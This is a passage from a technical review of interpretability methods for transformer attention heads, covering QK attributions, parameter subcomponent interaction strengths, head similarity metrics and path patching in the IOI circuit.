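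The information that Sally is an aunt came from an earlier group of heads, which attended from "Sally" to the first "Aunt". Their scores depended mostly on "first name" features on the query side and features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. The content of the tokens therefore mattered, whereas in the simplest account of induction a previous-token head attends purely by position. Position probably also plays a role here, because the heads would need to select the nearest title when a text contains several, but Kamath and colleagues leave this question open.

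For the steering test, they chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the keys of those heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

When they also froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. Freezing prevents this and gives a better estimate of the chosen heads' own contribution, but it also puts the model into a state it would not reach by itself. The number of heads counted as responsible for the behaviour therefore depends on whether the other heads can respond.

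A variation with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why pairs of features are more informative than separate lists of query and key features. At the second "Mary", features for "Mary" interacted with features for "token after Mary", while features for names of aunts and uncles interacted with one another. The two groups interacted only weakly with each other, so the head's attention depended on at least two independent comparisons.

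#### Antonyms

The model completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with *grand* ("big"). Kamath and colleagues had guessed that some heads turn concepts into their opposites. The head loadings supported this, since a limited number of heads accounted for the connections from "small" to "large" features. Features for "opposite" on the query side and for adjectives on the key side helped direct these heads' attention.

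Weakening the "opposite" features made *grand* much less likely, and the model predicted *petit* or similar words, such as *faible* ("weak"), instead. Weakening the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect. This supports the claim that the query features determine when these heads act, but it does not show how the OV matrices produce the opposite.

#### Multiple choice

In the third case, the model has to choose which of three years the Second World War ended in, and it correctly answers "B", for 1945. The heads responsible attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of this attention came from the query bias, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context. Query features related to multiple-choice questions strengthened this tendency.

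Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, either alone or while strengthening them on option A or C. They report that the model's answers supported their explanation. However, it remains unclear how the model uses its knowledge of history to recognise 1945 as correct. The graph showed features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but reconstruction errors obscured the connections between tokens.

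#### Checking whether a statement is true

One could have guessed the relevant features in the multiple-choice example from the prompt, but the result for a question about whether a banana is yellow was more surprising. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that appeared to compare the banana's colour with the colour in the question directly through their attention scores. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour before making the comparison.

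Features for "yellow" and "banana" together raise the attention scores of what the researchers call concordance heads and lower those of discordance heads. Features for "red" and "banana" do the reverse. The two groups of heads then write different features to the residual stream, which lead to "Yes" or "No". To test this, the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

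The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A feature for numbers five apart interacted with the features for "5" and "6", again with opposite signs in the two groups. Ranking heads by the size of their contributions would not have revealed this pattern, because it depends on the signs of particular pairs.

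## Parameter subcomponents measured with and without data

The features in a QK attribution come from a separate network trained on the model's activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the model's weight matrices into small pieces called subcomponents. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, led the project.

The paper defines two metrics for a pair of subcomponents, one from a layer's query matrix and one from its key matrix. The static interaction strength depends almost entirely on the weights, while the data-dependent interaction strength uses the activations from a particular prompt. Comparing the two can show what a weight-based score leaves out.

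Both subcomponents belong to the same attention layer, so the metrics help explain where heads attend but do not measure composition between heads in different layers. Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet extended the metrics to that case.

### Splitting the weights into subcomponents

The researchers trained a small model for this purpose, with four layers and 67 million parameters. It has rotary embeddings, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and six heads per layer with 128 dimensions each. Stacking the query matrices of a layer's six heads gives one 768 × 768 matrix, which the method writes as a sum of rank-one matrices:

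$$W_Q \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top} .$$

Each subcomponent reads the stream along one direction $v_c$. Its other vector $u_c$ has 768 entries, 128 for each head, so one subcomponent can contribute to the queries of all six heads, while a singular vector of one head's QK matrix applies only to that head. Unlike singular vectors, the read directions don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions.

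A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. During training, a second network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. A value of 0 means that fully or partly ablating the subcomponent should not change the model's output, and a value of 1 means that the subcomponent is needed to produce that output. Training lowers the causal importances as far as possible while keeping the ablated model's output close to the original.

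Ablating any combination of unimportant subcomponents must leave the output unchanged. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both has no effect but removing either one changes the output, so both count as important. To enforce this requirement, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between its causal importance and 1. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) chose these factors at random in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. The newer method adds adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the factors that damage the output most.

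In the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 on their own, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose how much of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to leave in. The six were therefore not a complete explanation, although the first result suggested they were. The researchers also used adversarial ablation to select a set of 150 subcomponents, which still gave 0.443 under the same attack.

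The full decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents in 24 matrices. Only about 10,000 are causally important often enough to count as in use, and about 205 are important at a typical token. Layer 1 uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 possible query-key pairs. All the examples below come from this layer, so q:316 means query subcomponent 316 and k:329 means key subcomponent 329.

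### The static interaction strength

As with features, the attention score splits into one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. Let $u_c^h$ be the part of a query subcomponent that belongs to head $h$, and $u_{c'}^h$ the corresponding part of a key subcomponent. The dot product $u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h$ is the obvious weight-based measure of their interaction, but it needs several corrections.

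The first concerns length. Doubling $v_c$ and halving $u_c$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged but halves the dot product. Multiplying the dot product by $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_{c'}\|$ removes this ambiguity.

Rotary embeddings make the interaction depend on distance, so the formula also has to include the rotation $R_{-\tau}$ for a key $\tau$ tokens before the query. The rotation acts on 64 pairs of coordinates in each head. If the two vectors have lengths $a_m$ and $b_m$ in pair $m$, with an angle $\phi_m$ from the query part to the key part, then

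$$(u_c^h)^{\top} R_{-\tau}\, u_{c'}^h = \sum_{m=1}^{64} a_m b_m \cos(\omega_m \tau - \phi_m),$$

where $\omega_m$ is the angle by which the pair turns per token. This explains how fixed weights can favour some distances. If a pair turns by 1 radian per token and $\phi_m = 0$, its cosine drops from 1 at distance zero to 0.54 at distance one and −0.42 at distance two. A pair that turns by 0.01 radians is still at 0.96 after 30 tokens. Subcomponents that mainly use fast pairs can therefore pick out nearby tokens, while those that use slow pairs respond to a token almost regardless of where it is.

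The sign is also ambiguous, because reversing both $u_c$ and $v_c$ gives the same matrix but reverses the dot product. Bushnaq and colleagues resolve this with data. They average $v_c \cdot x$ over the tokens where the subcomponent is causally important and take the sign of the result, $\eta_c = \pm 1$. The static interaction strength is then

$$I^h_{cc'}(\tau) = \eta_c\,\eta_{c'}\;\|v_c\|\,\|v_{c'}\|\;(u_c^h)^{\top} R_{-\tau}\, u_{c'}^h .$$

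A positive value means that the pair typically raises the attention score at that distance.

The score is static because it is the same for every prompt, but it isn't strictly data-free. It requires text to train the decomposition and then to determine the signs, whereas the composition score requires no text. The static score can also have the wrong sign. Bushnaq and colleagues saw indications that some decompositions contain subcomponents with two unrelated functions, one for positive activations and one for negative. The average sign fits only one of these functions, so the score has the wrong sign for the other.

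#### Comparing heads

Raw values are not comparable between heads, because each head has its own softmax. The researchers therefore standardise them within each head:

$$\tilde I^h_{cc'}(\tau) = \frac{I^h_{cc'}(\tau) - \mu_h}{\sigma_h},$$

where $\mu_h$ is the average strength in head $h$ over all pairs and distances, and $\sigma_h$ measures how widely the strengths vary around it (their standard deviation). A value of 3 means that the interaction is three standard deviations above the head's average.

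Bushnaq and colleagues justify the standardisation by saying that differences in scale and average don't matter because each head has its own softmax. This is only partly right, because adding a constant to all of a head's scores for one query leaves its attention pattern unchanged, but doubling the scores does not. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, doubling raises the top attention weight from 0.67 to 0.87. A head with large interaction strengths can therefore attend much more selectively than one with small strengths, and standardisation hides this difference.

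Subtracting $\mu_h$ also isn't quite the same as adding a constant to the scores, because different tokens activate different subcomponents. In a head with a negative average, a pair with no interaction gets a positive standardised value. The researchers mostly use the standardised score to find a head's unusual pairs. It is useful for that, but it cannot show that a pair matters equally in two heads.

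### The data-dependent interaction strength

On a particular prompt, the contribution of a pair to the attention score also depends on how strongly the two tokens activate its subcomponents. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, it is

$$D^h_{cc'}(i,j) = (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)\;(u_c^h)^{\top} R_{j-i}\, u_{c'}^h ,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the stream vectors after normalisation. Adding up all pairs gives

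$$\sum_{c,c'} D^h_{cc'}(i,j) = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s^h_{ij} .$$

This sum is exact only if it includes both the subcomponents that are never causally important and the small remainder the decomposition leaves over, so the 720 pairs in regular use need not add up to the full score.

The two metrics are closely related. Writing $\hat v_c$ for the read direction scaled to length one,

$$D^h_{cc'}(i,j) = I^h_{cc'}(i-j)\;(\eta_c\, \hat v_c \cdot x_i)\,(\eta_{c'}\, \hat v_{c'} \cdot x_j).$$

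The static strength of a pair is what it would contribute if each token's component along the corresponding read direction had its usual sign and a magnitude of one. The components of real tokens can be far from these values. A pair with a static strength of 2 contributes only 0.1 if its components are 0.1 and 0.5. A pair with a static strength of 0.5 contributes 3 if its components are 3 and 2. Ranking by static strength would put these pairs in the wrong order for a prompt with those components.

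The data-dependent score divides up an attention score, and as with any such division, a large contribution does not necessarily affect where the head attends after the softmax.

### Three behaviours in one attention layer

Bushnaq and colleagues studied three behaviours of layer 1, which involve six subcomponents.

| Subcomponent | Where it is causally important |
|---|---|
| q:316 | 96.7% of all tokens |
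| k:329 | 99.8% of all tokens |
| k:119 | 16% of tokens, including punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" |
| q:308 | Mostly forms of "be" and similar verbs after "it", "there" or "here" |
| k:218 | "it" |
| k:485 | "there", "here" or "it", if such a verb follows |

The importance of k:485 can depend on a later word because the network that predicts causal importance receives the whole text. The model itself still processes "there" without any information about the next word.

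#### Attention to recent tokens

L1H1 is the layer's clearest previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the preceding token on average, though several other heads also attend substantially to that token. To find the subcomponents responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues began with q:316 and k:329, which have the largest weights in their matrices and are the most frequently important. They therefore did not find this pair from the static score alone.

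The interaction between the two subcomponents is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, both in L1H1 and in other heads. Because both subcomponents are active on nearly every token, the pair acts almost like a fixed bonus for positions close to the query, whatever the tokens are.

The data-dependent scores confirmed that the pair contributes enough to matter on actual prompts. Subtracting its contribution from the attention scores and recalculating the softmax removed the attention to recent tokens in all heads that tended moderately or strongly to attend to them. This calculation did not run the rest of the model with the new attention pattern.

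The researchers also ablated query subcomponents in the model itself. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens across heads, while removing other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. This is the best causal evidence among the three cases, but it doesn't isolate the pair, because removing q:316 also eliminates its interactions with other keys. Ablating k:329 would be a useful second test. The researchers measured attention rather than predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's output depends on this behaviour.

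#### Attention to syntax boundaries

The query subcomponent q:316 also interacts with k:119, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and newlines. In several heads, including L1H1, the static score for this pair tends to be strongest at longer distances. From the weights alone, one would expect these heads to attend to punctuation well before the current token.

The results on prompts are different for most heads. The pair contributes substantially to attention on earlier full stops, commas and newlines, but only L1H4 seems to maintain this attention over many tokens. L1H0 and L1H5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, L1H2 attends weakly to very recent ones, and in L1H1 the main effect is that boundary tokens attend more to themselves. L1H3's behavior is less clear, but it seems to respond to a smaller set of boundary tokens.

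Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that other pairs compete for attention at long distances. This is plausible, especially since q:316 and k:329 favour nearby tokens in the same heads. A static score for one pair cannot capture this competition because the softmax compares scores summed over all pairs.

Bushnaq and colleagues report no separate ablation for this behaviour. Removing q:316 would not isolate it, since that would also remove the attention to recent tokens. A clean experiment would remove k:119 and measure attention to punctuation at each distance. The behaviour's function is also a guess. Knowing where the last boundary was could help the model close brackets or continue a list, but they did not trace how later layers use the information.

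#### "It is" and "there is"

Linguists call verbs such as "be", "seem" and "remain" copulas when they link a subject to a description. The query subcomponent q:308 is strongly active on most copulas, but it is usually causally important only after words such as "it" or "there". In "she is", for example, it is typically active but not causally important.

The static score may explain why q:308's activity on "is" can have little effect on attention. The strongest distance-dependent interactions of q:308 are with k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If neither key subcomponent is active at an earlier token, q:308 has little to interact with. Both interactions are strongest in L1H3 and second strongest in L1H5.

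The data-dependent scores showed that in text with "it is" or "it seems", q:308 and k:218 contribute strongly to attention from the verb back to "it", nearly all of it in L1H3. The interaction often remains strong at long distances, so a verb can mistakenly attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This error is not apparent from the labels "it" and "copula". In one prompt containing "make it probable", k:218 contributed to attention on "it" but k:485 did not, so the two have overlapping but not identical functions.

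No ablation tests this account directly. The causal importances support it, but they are a trained network's predictions of what ablation would do. A direct test would remove k:218 and check whether "is" attends less to "it" and whether the model then predicts different continuations.

This case also complicates the claim that attention behaviours span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that q:308 has most of its weight in L1H3, some in L1H5, and almost none elsewhere. A researcher studying L1H3 alone could have found most of this behaviour.

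### Whether several heads copy the same information

If five heads all attend to the previous token, they could be copying the same information or different parts of it. To distinguish these possibilities, Bushnaq and colleagues compared what the heads' OV matrices read and write. For each head they form the matrices

$$M^{\text{read}} = W_{OV}^{\top} W_{OV}, \qquad M^{\text{write}} = W_{OV} W_{OV}^{\top},$$

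and they compare heads $a$ and $b$ by treating each matrix as one long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the heads read along directions $r_i$ and $r'_j$ with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$, the similarity of their read matrices is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i^2\, b_j^2\, (r_i \cdot r'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^4}} .$$

$S$ is 0 if the heads read from perpendicular subspaces and 1 if their read matrices are the same up to scale. Its numerator resembles the squared composition score, but it compares what two heads read, whereas the composition score compares what one head writes with what the other reads. If each head reads all its dimensions equally strongly, $S$ is the Projection Kernel divided by the number of dimensions each head reads.

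Two heads may share a direction along which residual stream vectors from real text hardly vary. The researchers therefore rescale $W_{OV}$ to weight each direction by how much the data varies along it. Suppose that head A reads $e_1$ and $e_2$ and head B reads $e_1$ and $e_3$, all with strength 1. Without data, their similarity is 0.5. On text where the stream varies three times as much along $e_1$ as along the other two directions, the similarity rises to 0.99. On text where the stream varies only a third as much along $e_1$, the similarity falls to 0.01.

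Choosing the text also lets researchers study one behaviour at a time. To examine the boundary behaviour, the researchers used only tokens where k:119 is causally important. The same kind of filter does not help with the previous-token behaviour, because k:329 is important on nearly every token.

#### The random baseline and the result

For random matrices without data weighting, Bushnaq and colleagues derive the approximation

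$$\mathbb{E}[S] \approx \frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d + d_{\text{head}} + 1} = \frac{128}{897} \approx 0.143,$$

and a simulation with 1,000 pairs of matrices gave the same value. The weighted similarities need a separate baseline. If the stream varies mainly along a few directions, those directions dominate every head's matrix, and even unrelated heads look similar. The researchers estimate this baseline by applying the same weighting to random matrices.

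The comparison covered every head in the layer except L1H4, which seemed to contribute little to attending to the previous token. Read similarities between the heads were close to or slightly below the random baseline, and write similarities were close to or slightly above it. L1H1's read similarity was near the baseline with L1H0 and L1H2 but much lower with the other heads. For the boundary behaviour, write similarities were again somewhat higher than chance, but the heads did not read from very similar subspaces.

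Bushnaq and colleagues describe these effects as weak but still conclude that the heads tend to carry information from distinct subspaces. A section heading in the paper goes further and calls the subspaces "non-overlapping", which the numbers don't support. Six heads with 128 dimensions each could divide the stream's 768 dimensions without overlap, and their read similarities would then all be zero. Similarities near the random baseline suggest that training did little to separate or align most of these heads.

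Several heads can also share one important direction even when the average is near random. The researchers ranked value subcomponents by how well they matched each head's OV matrix on the k:119 tokens, and v:984, which responds to punctuation and symbols, was in the top five for all six heads. This could mean that every head copies similar information about punctuation. But the ranking favours subcomponents with large weights, so v:984 might rank highly just because it is large.

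### Whether a head is the right unit

In the case studies, one query subcomponent contributes to the same behaviour in several heads, which challenges the use of the head as the basic unit in most attention metrics. Bushnaq and colleagues see the shared subcomponent as evidence that the heads carry out a computation together.

The decomposition could produce the same result if each head worked independently. Suppose five heads each have their own previous-token mechanism, and all read the same nearly constant direction $v$ from the stream. The sum of these five pieces is still a rank-one matrix. Listing them separately would add five important subcomponents at almost every token, whereas combining them adds one, so the training objective favours the combination. Ablating q:316 then removes all five mechanisms at once, which shows that the heads share an input, but not that any depends on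 the others. Removing q:316 from one head at a time would be more informative.

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for stronger evidence in larger models. In preliminary work by Jermyn and colleagues, features that could use only one head were less efficient and harder to interpret than those that could combine several, and they more often attended between tokens with no apparent relation. In another experiment, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of an 18-layer model. An autoencoder trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed roughly half as many active features to reach the same error as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately.

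Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention representations span layers. A simpler explanation is that both layers read their values from the same residual stream. Any feature that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in both sets of values, but a joint autoencoder has to represent it only once. That alone could halve the number of active features. As with q:316, it is hard to distinguish shared input from joint computation.

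Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, suspect that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They want a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The previous-token behaviour would not qualify, because it is easy to recognise in L1H1 alone. Toy models don't settle the question. Luger, Kamath and colleagues doubt that these models reproduce what happens in real heads, and the tasks may divide too neatly. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* discusses an example in which one head makes a prediction and another cancels it where it does not apply.

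The evidence is stronger for the opposite case, a single head with several behaviours. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps keep track of line width by attending from one newline to an earlier one. The same head also connects the two tokens of a year such as "1776" and the parts of long words that the tokeniser splits. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. A metric that gives the head a single number, like the composition score, therefore mixes the three behaviours.

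#### Rank-one pieces and wider behaviours

Subcomponents can separate behaviours that share a head, but they may split a single behaviour into too many pieces. Luger and colleagues describe a head that appears to find whichever earlier content is relevant to the next word, including the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It uses different features in different contexts, but its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. They think the head may have a single behaviour that needs many dimensions, though they are not fully convinced.

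They also suspect that a sum of heads with one-dimensional queries, keys and values cannot approximate every real head well. This objection does not apply directly to subcomponents, because Bushnaq and colleagues add the contributions of all pairs before a single softmax. The full set can therefore reproduce a head almost exactly, but this leaves open whether a small number of pairs is enough to understand the head.

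Jermyn and colleagues tried a similar approach, using rank-one query and key features that each had a single partner, but could not match the original attention patterns well with a reasonably small number of active features. One possible reason is that some query features need more than one partner. In the case studies, the query subcomponent q:316 interacts with both k:329 and k:119, and q:308 interacts with both k:218 and k:485. Single-partner features would need two copies of the query feature to represent either case. This is only a conjecture, because the models and training methods differ so much.

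Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely used it. It groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token. A query and a key usually interact across two tokens, so the method could miss the pairings that matter most in attention.

### How stable the subcomponents are

Both interaction strengths inherit any errors in the decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with nonzero causal importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level that the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition is also far from passing the adversarial test. Ablating supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 optimisation steps and 25 with 160 steps. The researchers point out that complete robustness may be undesirable, because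 a strong enough optimiser can exploit random noise in unused weights, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

A new training run also yields different subcomponents. Across random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's read direction and the most similar one in another run was 0.52, and for the write direction $u_c$ it was 0.48. Both are well above the 0.13 of untrained subcomponents but correspond to angles of around 60 degrees. For entire rank-one matrices, the average was 0.28. Transcoders, which imitate MLP layers with sparse features, reached 0.81 with their usual training objective.

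The number of subcomponents in use is much more stable. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight. So the method does not keep dividing the network more finely when more subcomponents are available, but the subcomponents themselves vary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a claim about q:316 and k:329 concerns one of them, and it would be worth checking whether other runs contain a pair with the same dependence on distance and the same effect when ablated.

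All three behaviours come from one layer of one small model. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but this is an engineering forecast that the case studies do not test. A larger model would have many more pairs, and the current analysis relies heavily on researchers choosing promising pairs from plots and reading prompts to work out what they do.

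It is easy to miss the limits of a behaviour when reading examples. When Luger and colleagues tested every year in a fixed sentence, the line-width head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had shown this cutoff. For another head, they generated 185 sentences in which one of five cities was not in the named country. The country's name attended most to the foreign city in 98% of these sentences, but the pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on the "it is" interaction, although it would be easy to generate sentences with "it", "she" and "there" at controlled distances from the verb.

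## Intervening on one head and measuring the effect on another

To measure how one head affects another, researchers change the first head's output while the model runs and measure how later heads or the prediction change. Ablation replaces the head's output everywhere, while path patching changes only what it sends to the queries, keys or values of another head. These interventions show what the model would have done if the head's output had been different. Attributions to earlier heads and the interaction strengths of subcomponents do not show this, because they divide up an attention score that the model has already computed.

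### What to put in place of a head's output

Later layers always receive some vector, so removing a head's output means putting another vector in its place. Researchers commonly use one of three:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different prompt.

Suppose a head writes along one direction, with strength 6 if the first name in a sentence occurs again and strength 4 if the second name does, and the two cases are equally common. Later layers are tuned to a baseline of about 5 and respond to deviations from it. Zero ablation moves the signal five units from that baseline, although the meaningful deviation is only one unit. Mean ablation inserts 5, which removes the information about the names, but the head never produces that value. Resample ablation inserts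 4 or 6, which are both normal values, but half of the replacements change nothing.

Zero ablation assumes that zero is neutral for the later layers. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, possibly because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts and so preserves whatever those prompts have in common. The result therefore depends on which reference prompts are used. In every IOI prompt one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name has been repeated. To remove it, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to avoid mixing grammatical roles.

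Resample ablation replaces a head's original information with different information, so a head that helped the model may now mislead it. It also needs many samples. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts and found substantial variation between them.

### Path patching

Each of these ablations changes the input to all later components. A worse prediction shows that the head mattered, but not which later head used its output. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to find this out. It can test, for example, whether the S-inhibition head L8H6 affects the queries of the name mover L9H9.

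1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on an altered prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, and record L8H6's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with L8H6's output from the altered prompt, keeping all other heads at their recorded outputs. Save the query that L9H9 would compute from this input.
4. Run the original prompt a last time and give L9H9 the saved query. L8H6 keeps its original output, and everything after L9H9 responds normally.
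5. Compare the prediction with that of the first run.

Fixing the other heads in step 3 prevents the change from reaching L9H9 through a third head. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs and normalisation respond to the change, so a "direct" path between two heads can still pass through MLPs. Path patching therefore includes this route, which the composition score omits.

The calculation has a close link to Q-composition. If $o_i$ and $o'_i$ are the sender's outputs on the original and altered prompts, and the MLPs and normalisation play no part, the receiver's attention score changes by

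$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{(o'_i - o_i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

This is the Q-composition term with the sender's output replaced by the change in that output. Step 4 also accounts for the softmax, unlike attributions to a single score.

Researchers can measure the effect at the receiver, as a change in L9H9's attention, or at the output, as a change in the logit difference between the two names. The output measure shows whether the connection matters for the task, but it can understate the connection's importance if heads after L9H9 compensate for the change.

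Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Testing all 28,512 combinations of sender, receiver and input type in GPT-2 small this way would take over 11 million runs for steps 3 and 4 alone, while gradient-based estimates need only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues avoided most of these runs by starting at the output. They first patched the path from each head to the final residual stream. Patching L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, so they identified these heads as name movers. Patching L10H7 and L11H10 caused a large increase. These two "negative name movers" lower the logits of the names they attend to, and the researchers speculate that the heads keep the model from being very confident when it is wrong.

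Next, the researchers looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend. They tested only the queries at the final "to", because the name movers' values seemed simply to copy names and the key at "Mary" cannot reflect the second "John", which comes later in the sentence. Patching the paths from L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 to these queries significantly lowered the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

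"Interpretability in the Wild" tests what the four S-inhibition heads send by replacing their entire outputs with outputs from modified prompts. The modifications change which name the sentence repeats, whether the repeated name comes first or second, or both. The table shows the average logit difference after each replacement.

| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Opposite position |
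|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both kinds of information were reversed, the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Position mattered more than twice as much as the name itself. The single directions that Merullo and colleagues later isolated encode position, so the information about the name presumably travels along other directions. These replacements reached every later component, so the numbers measure the total influence of the four heads, not just their effect on the name movers' queries.

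The third round tested the inputs to the S-inhibition heads. Changes to their queries had no significant effect, but four heads affected them through their values: the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 and the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9. Replacing these four heads' outputs to reverse the position information reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

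Three further heads helped the model by influencing the keys of the S-inhibition heads. The effect of L0H1 and L3H0 through the keys was apparently the opposite of their effect through the values. An experiment that removes the whole output of L3H0 would measure only the combined effect.

Wang and colleagues patched paths to the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John" and found the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11. Patching paths to the induction heads' queries had no significant effect, so query-based induction does not seem to play a role here.

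### Testing a claim about a whole set of paths

Each of these experiments changes one path and leaves the rest intact. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse procedure, in which a researcher lists all the paths thought to matter and gives every other path input from a different prompt. If the list is right, the output should stay the same.

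The difficulty is that paths share components. In a two-layer network that computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x ,$$

$f_0$ affects the output both directly and through $f_1$. The method therefore treats the four occurrences of $x$ as separate inputs, one for each path. To test the claim that $f_1$ makes no use of $f_0$'s output, one changes only the $x$ inside the first $f_0$:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

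Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the average error of a hypothesis with the error that results when no path is supposed to matter:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the listed paths intact}}{\text{average change with no paths intact}} .$$

One experiment used a two-layer attention-only model with two induction heads, L1H5 and L1H6, and 100,000 excerpts of ordinary text. The researchers measured the absolute change in the loss on each token, and their hypotheses concerned only paths through the two induction heads. They started with the standard account of induction and added paths in stages.

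| Paths that supposedly matter | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The token itself to queries and values; the previous-token head to keys | 28.2% |
| Also what other first-layer heads copy from the relevant token | 48.6% |
| Also information from the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also information about the attended token itself, for the keys of L1H5 | 73.5% |

The standard account explained just over a quarter of what the two heads do. Part of the gap comes from longer matches, since one first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, as in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. Another part comes from L1H5, which also attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to occur again, whatever came before them. With the first three sets of paths, the hypothesis left about a quarter of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but over half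 on tokens where copying any earlier token helps.

The increase from 28.2% to 73.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a hypothesis that includes every path automatically scores 100%. When two hypotheses have the same number of paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generally prefer the one with the lower error. But the separate stages show which simplifications fail, which a composition score between two heads cannot do.

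### Ablating one type of composition at a time

Path patching can also test a type of composition throughout a model. To measure V-composition, Elhage and colleagues removed all virtual attention heads at once. If $h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ with its attention pattern held fixed, the final stream of a two-layer attention-only model is

$$x_0 + \sum_h h(x_0) + \sum_{h_1,\,h_2} h_2\big(h_1(x_0)\big),$$

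where $x_0$ is the embeddings, $h$ runs over all heads, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ run over the heads in the first and second layer. The last sum contains the virtual heads. None of these terms exists separately in the running model, so the researchers remove them indirectly.

1. They run the model normally and record all attention patterns.
2. They run it with these patterns fixed and keep every head's output out of the stream, but save it. The prediction now depends only on the embeddings.
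3. They run it again, adding the saved outputs in place of the new ones. The prediction now includes each head acting on the embeddings, but no head acting on another head's output.
4. Each further run adds paths through one more head. In a two-layer model, the next run restores the full computation.

The difference in loss between consecutive runs measures what the longer paths add. In the two-layer model, the virtual heads added little, and single heads in the second layer mattered most.

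This does not mean the second layer could work without the first, because the experiment fixes the attention patterns. The induction heads still attend to the right tokens even when no later head receives the previous-token head's output. The experiment also measures all virtual heads together, so it would miss individual ones whose effects cancel out.

Adhikari instead ablated each of the three types of composition separately, in a model with two layers of one head each. The model had learned the symbolic version of IOI, which has only 60 possible prompts. To ablate each one, he subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values.

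| Type of composition removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query | about 100% |
| Value | about 93% |
| Key | about 27% |

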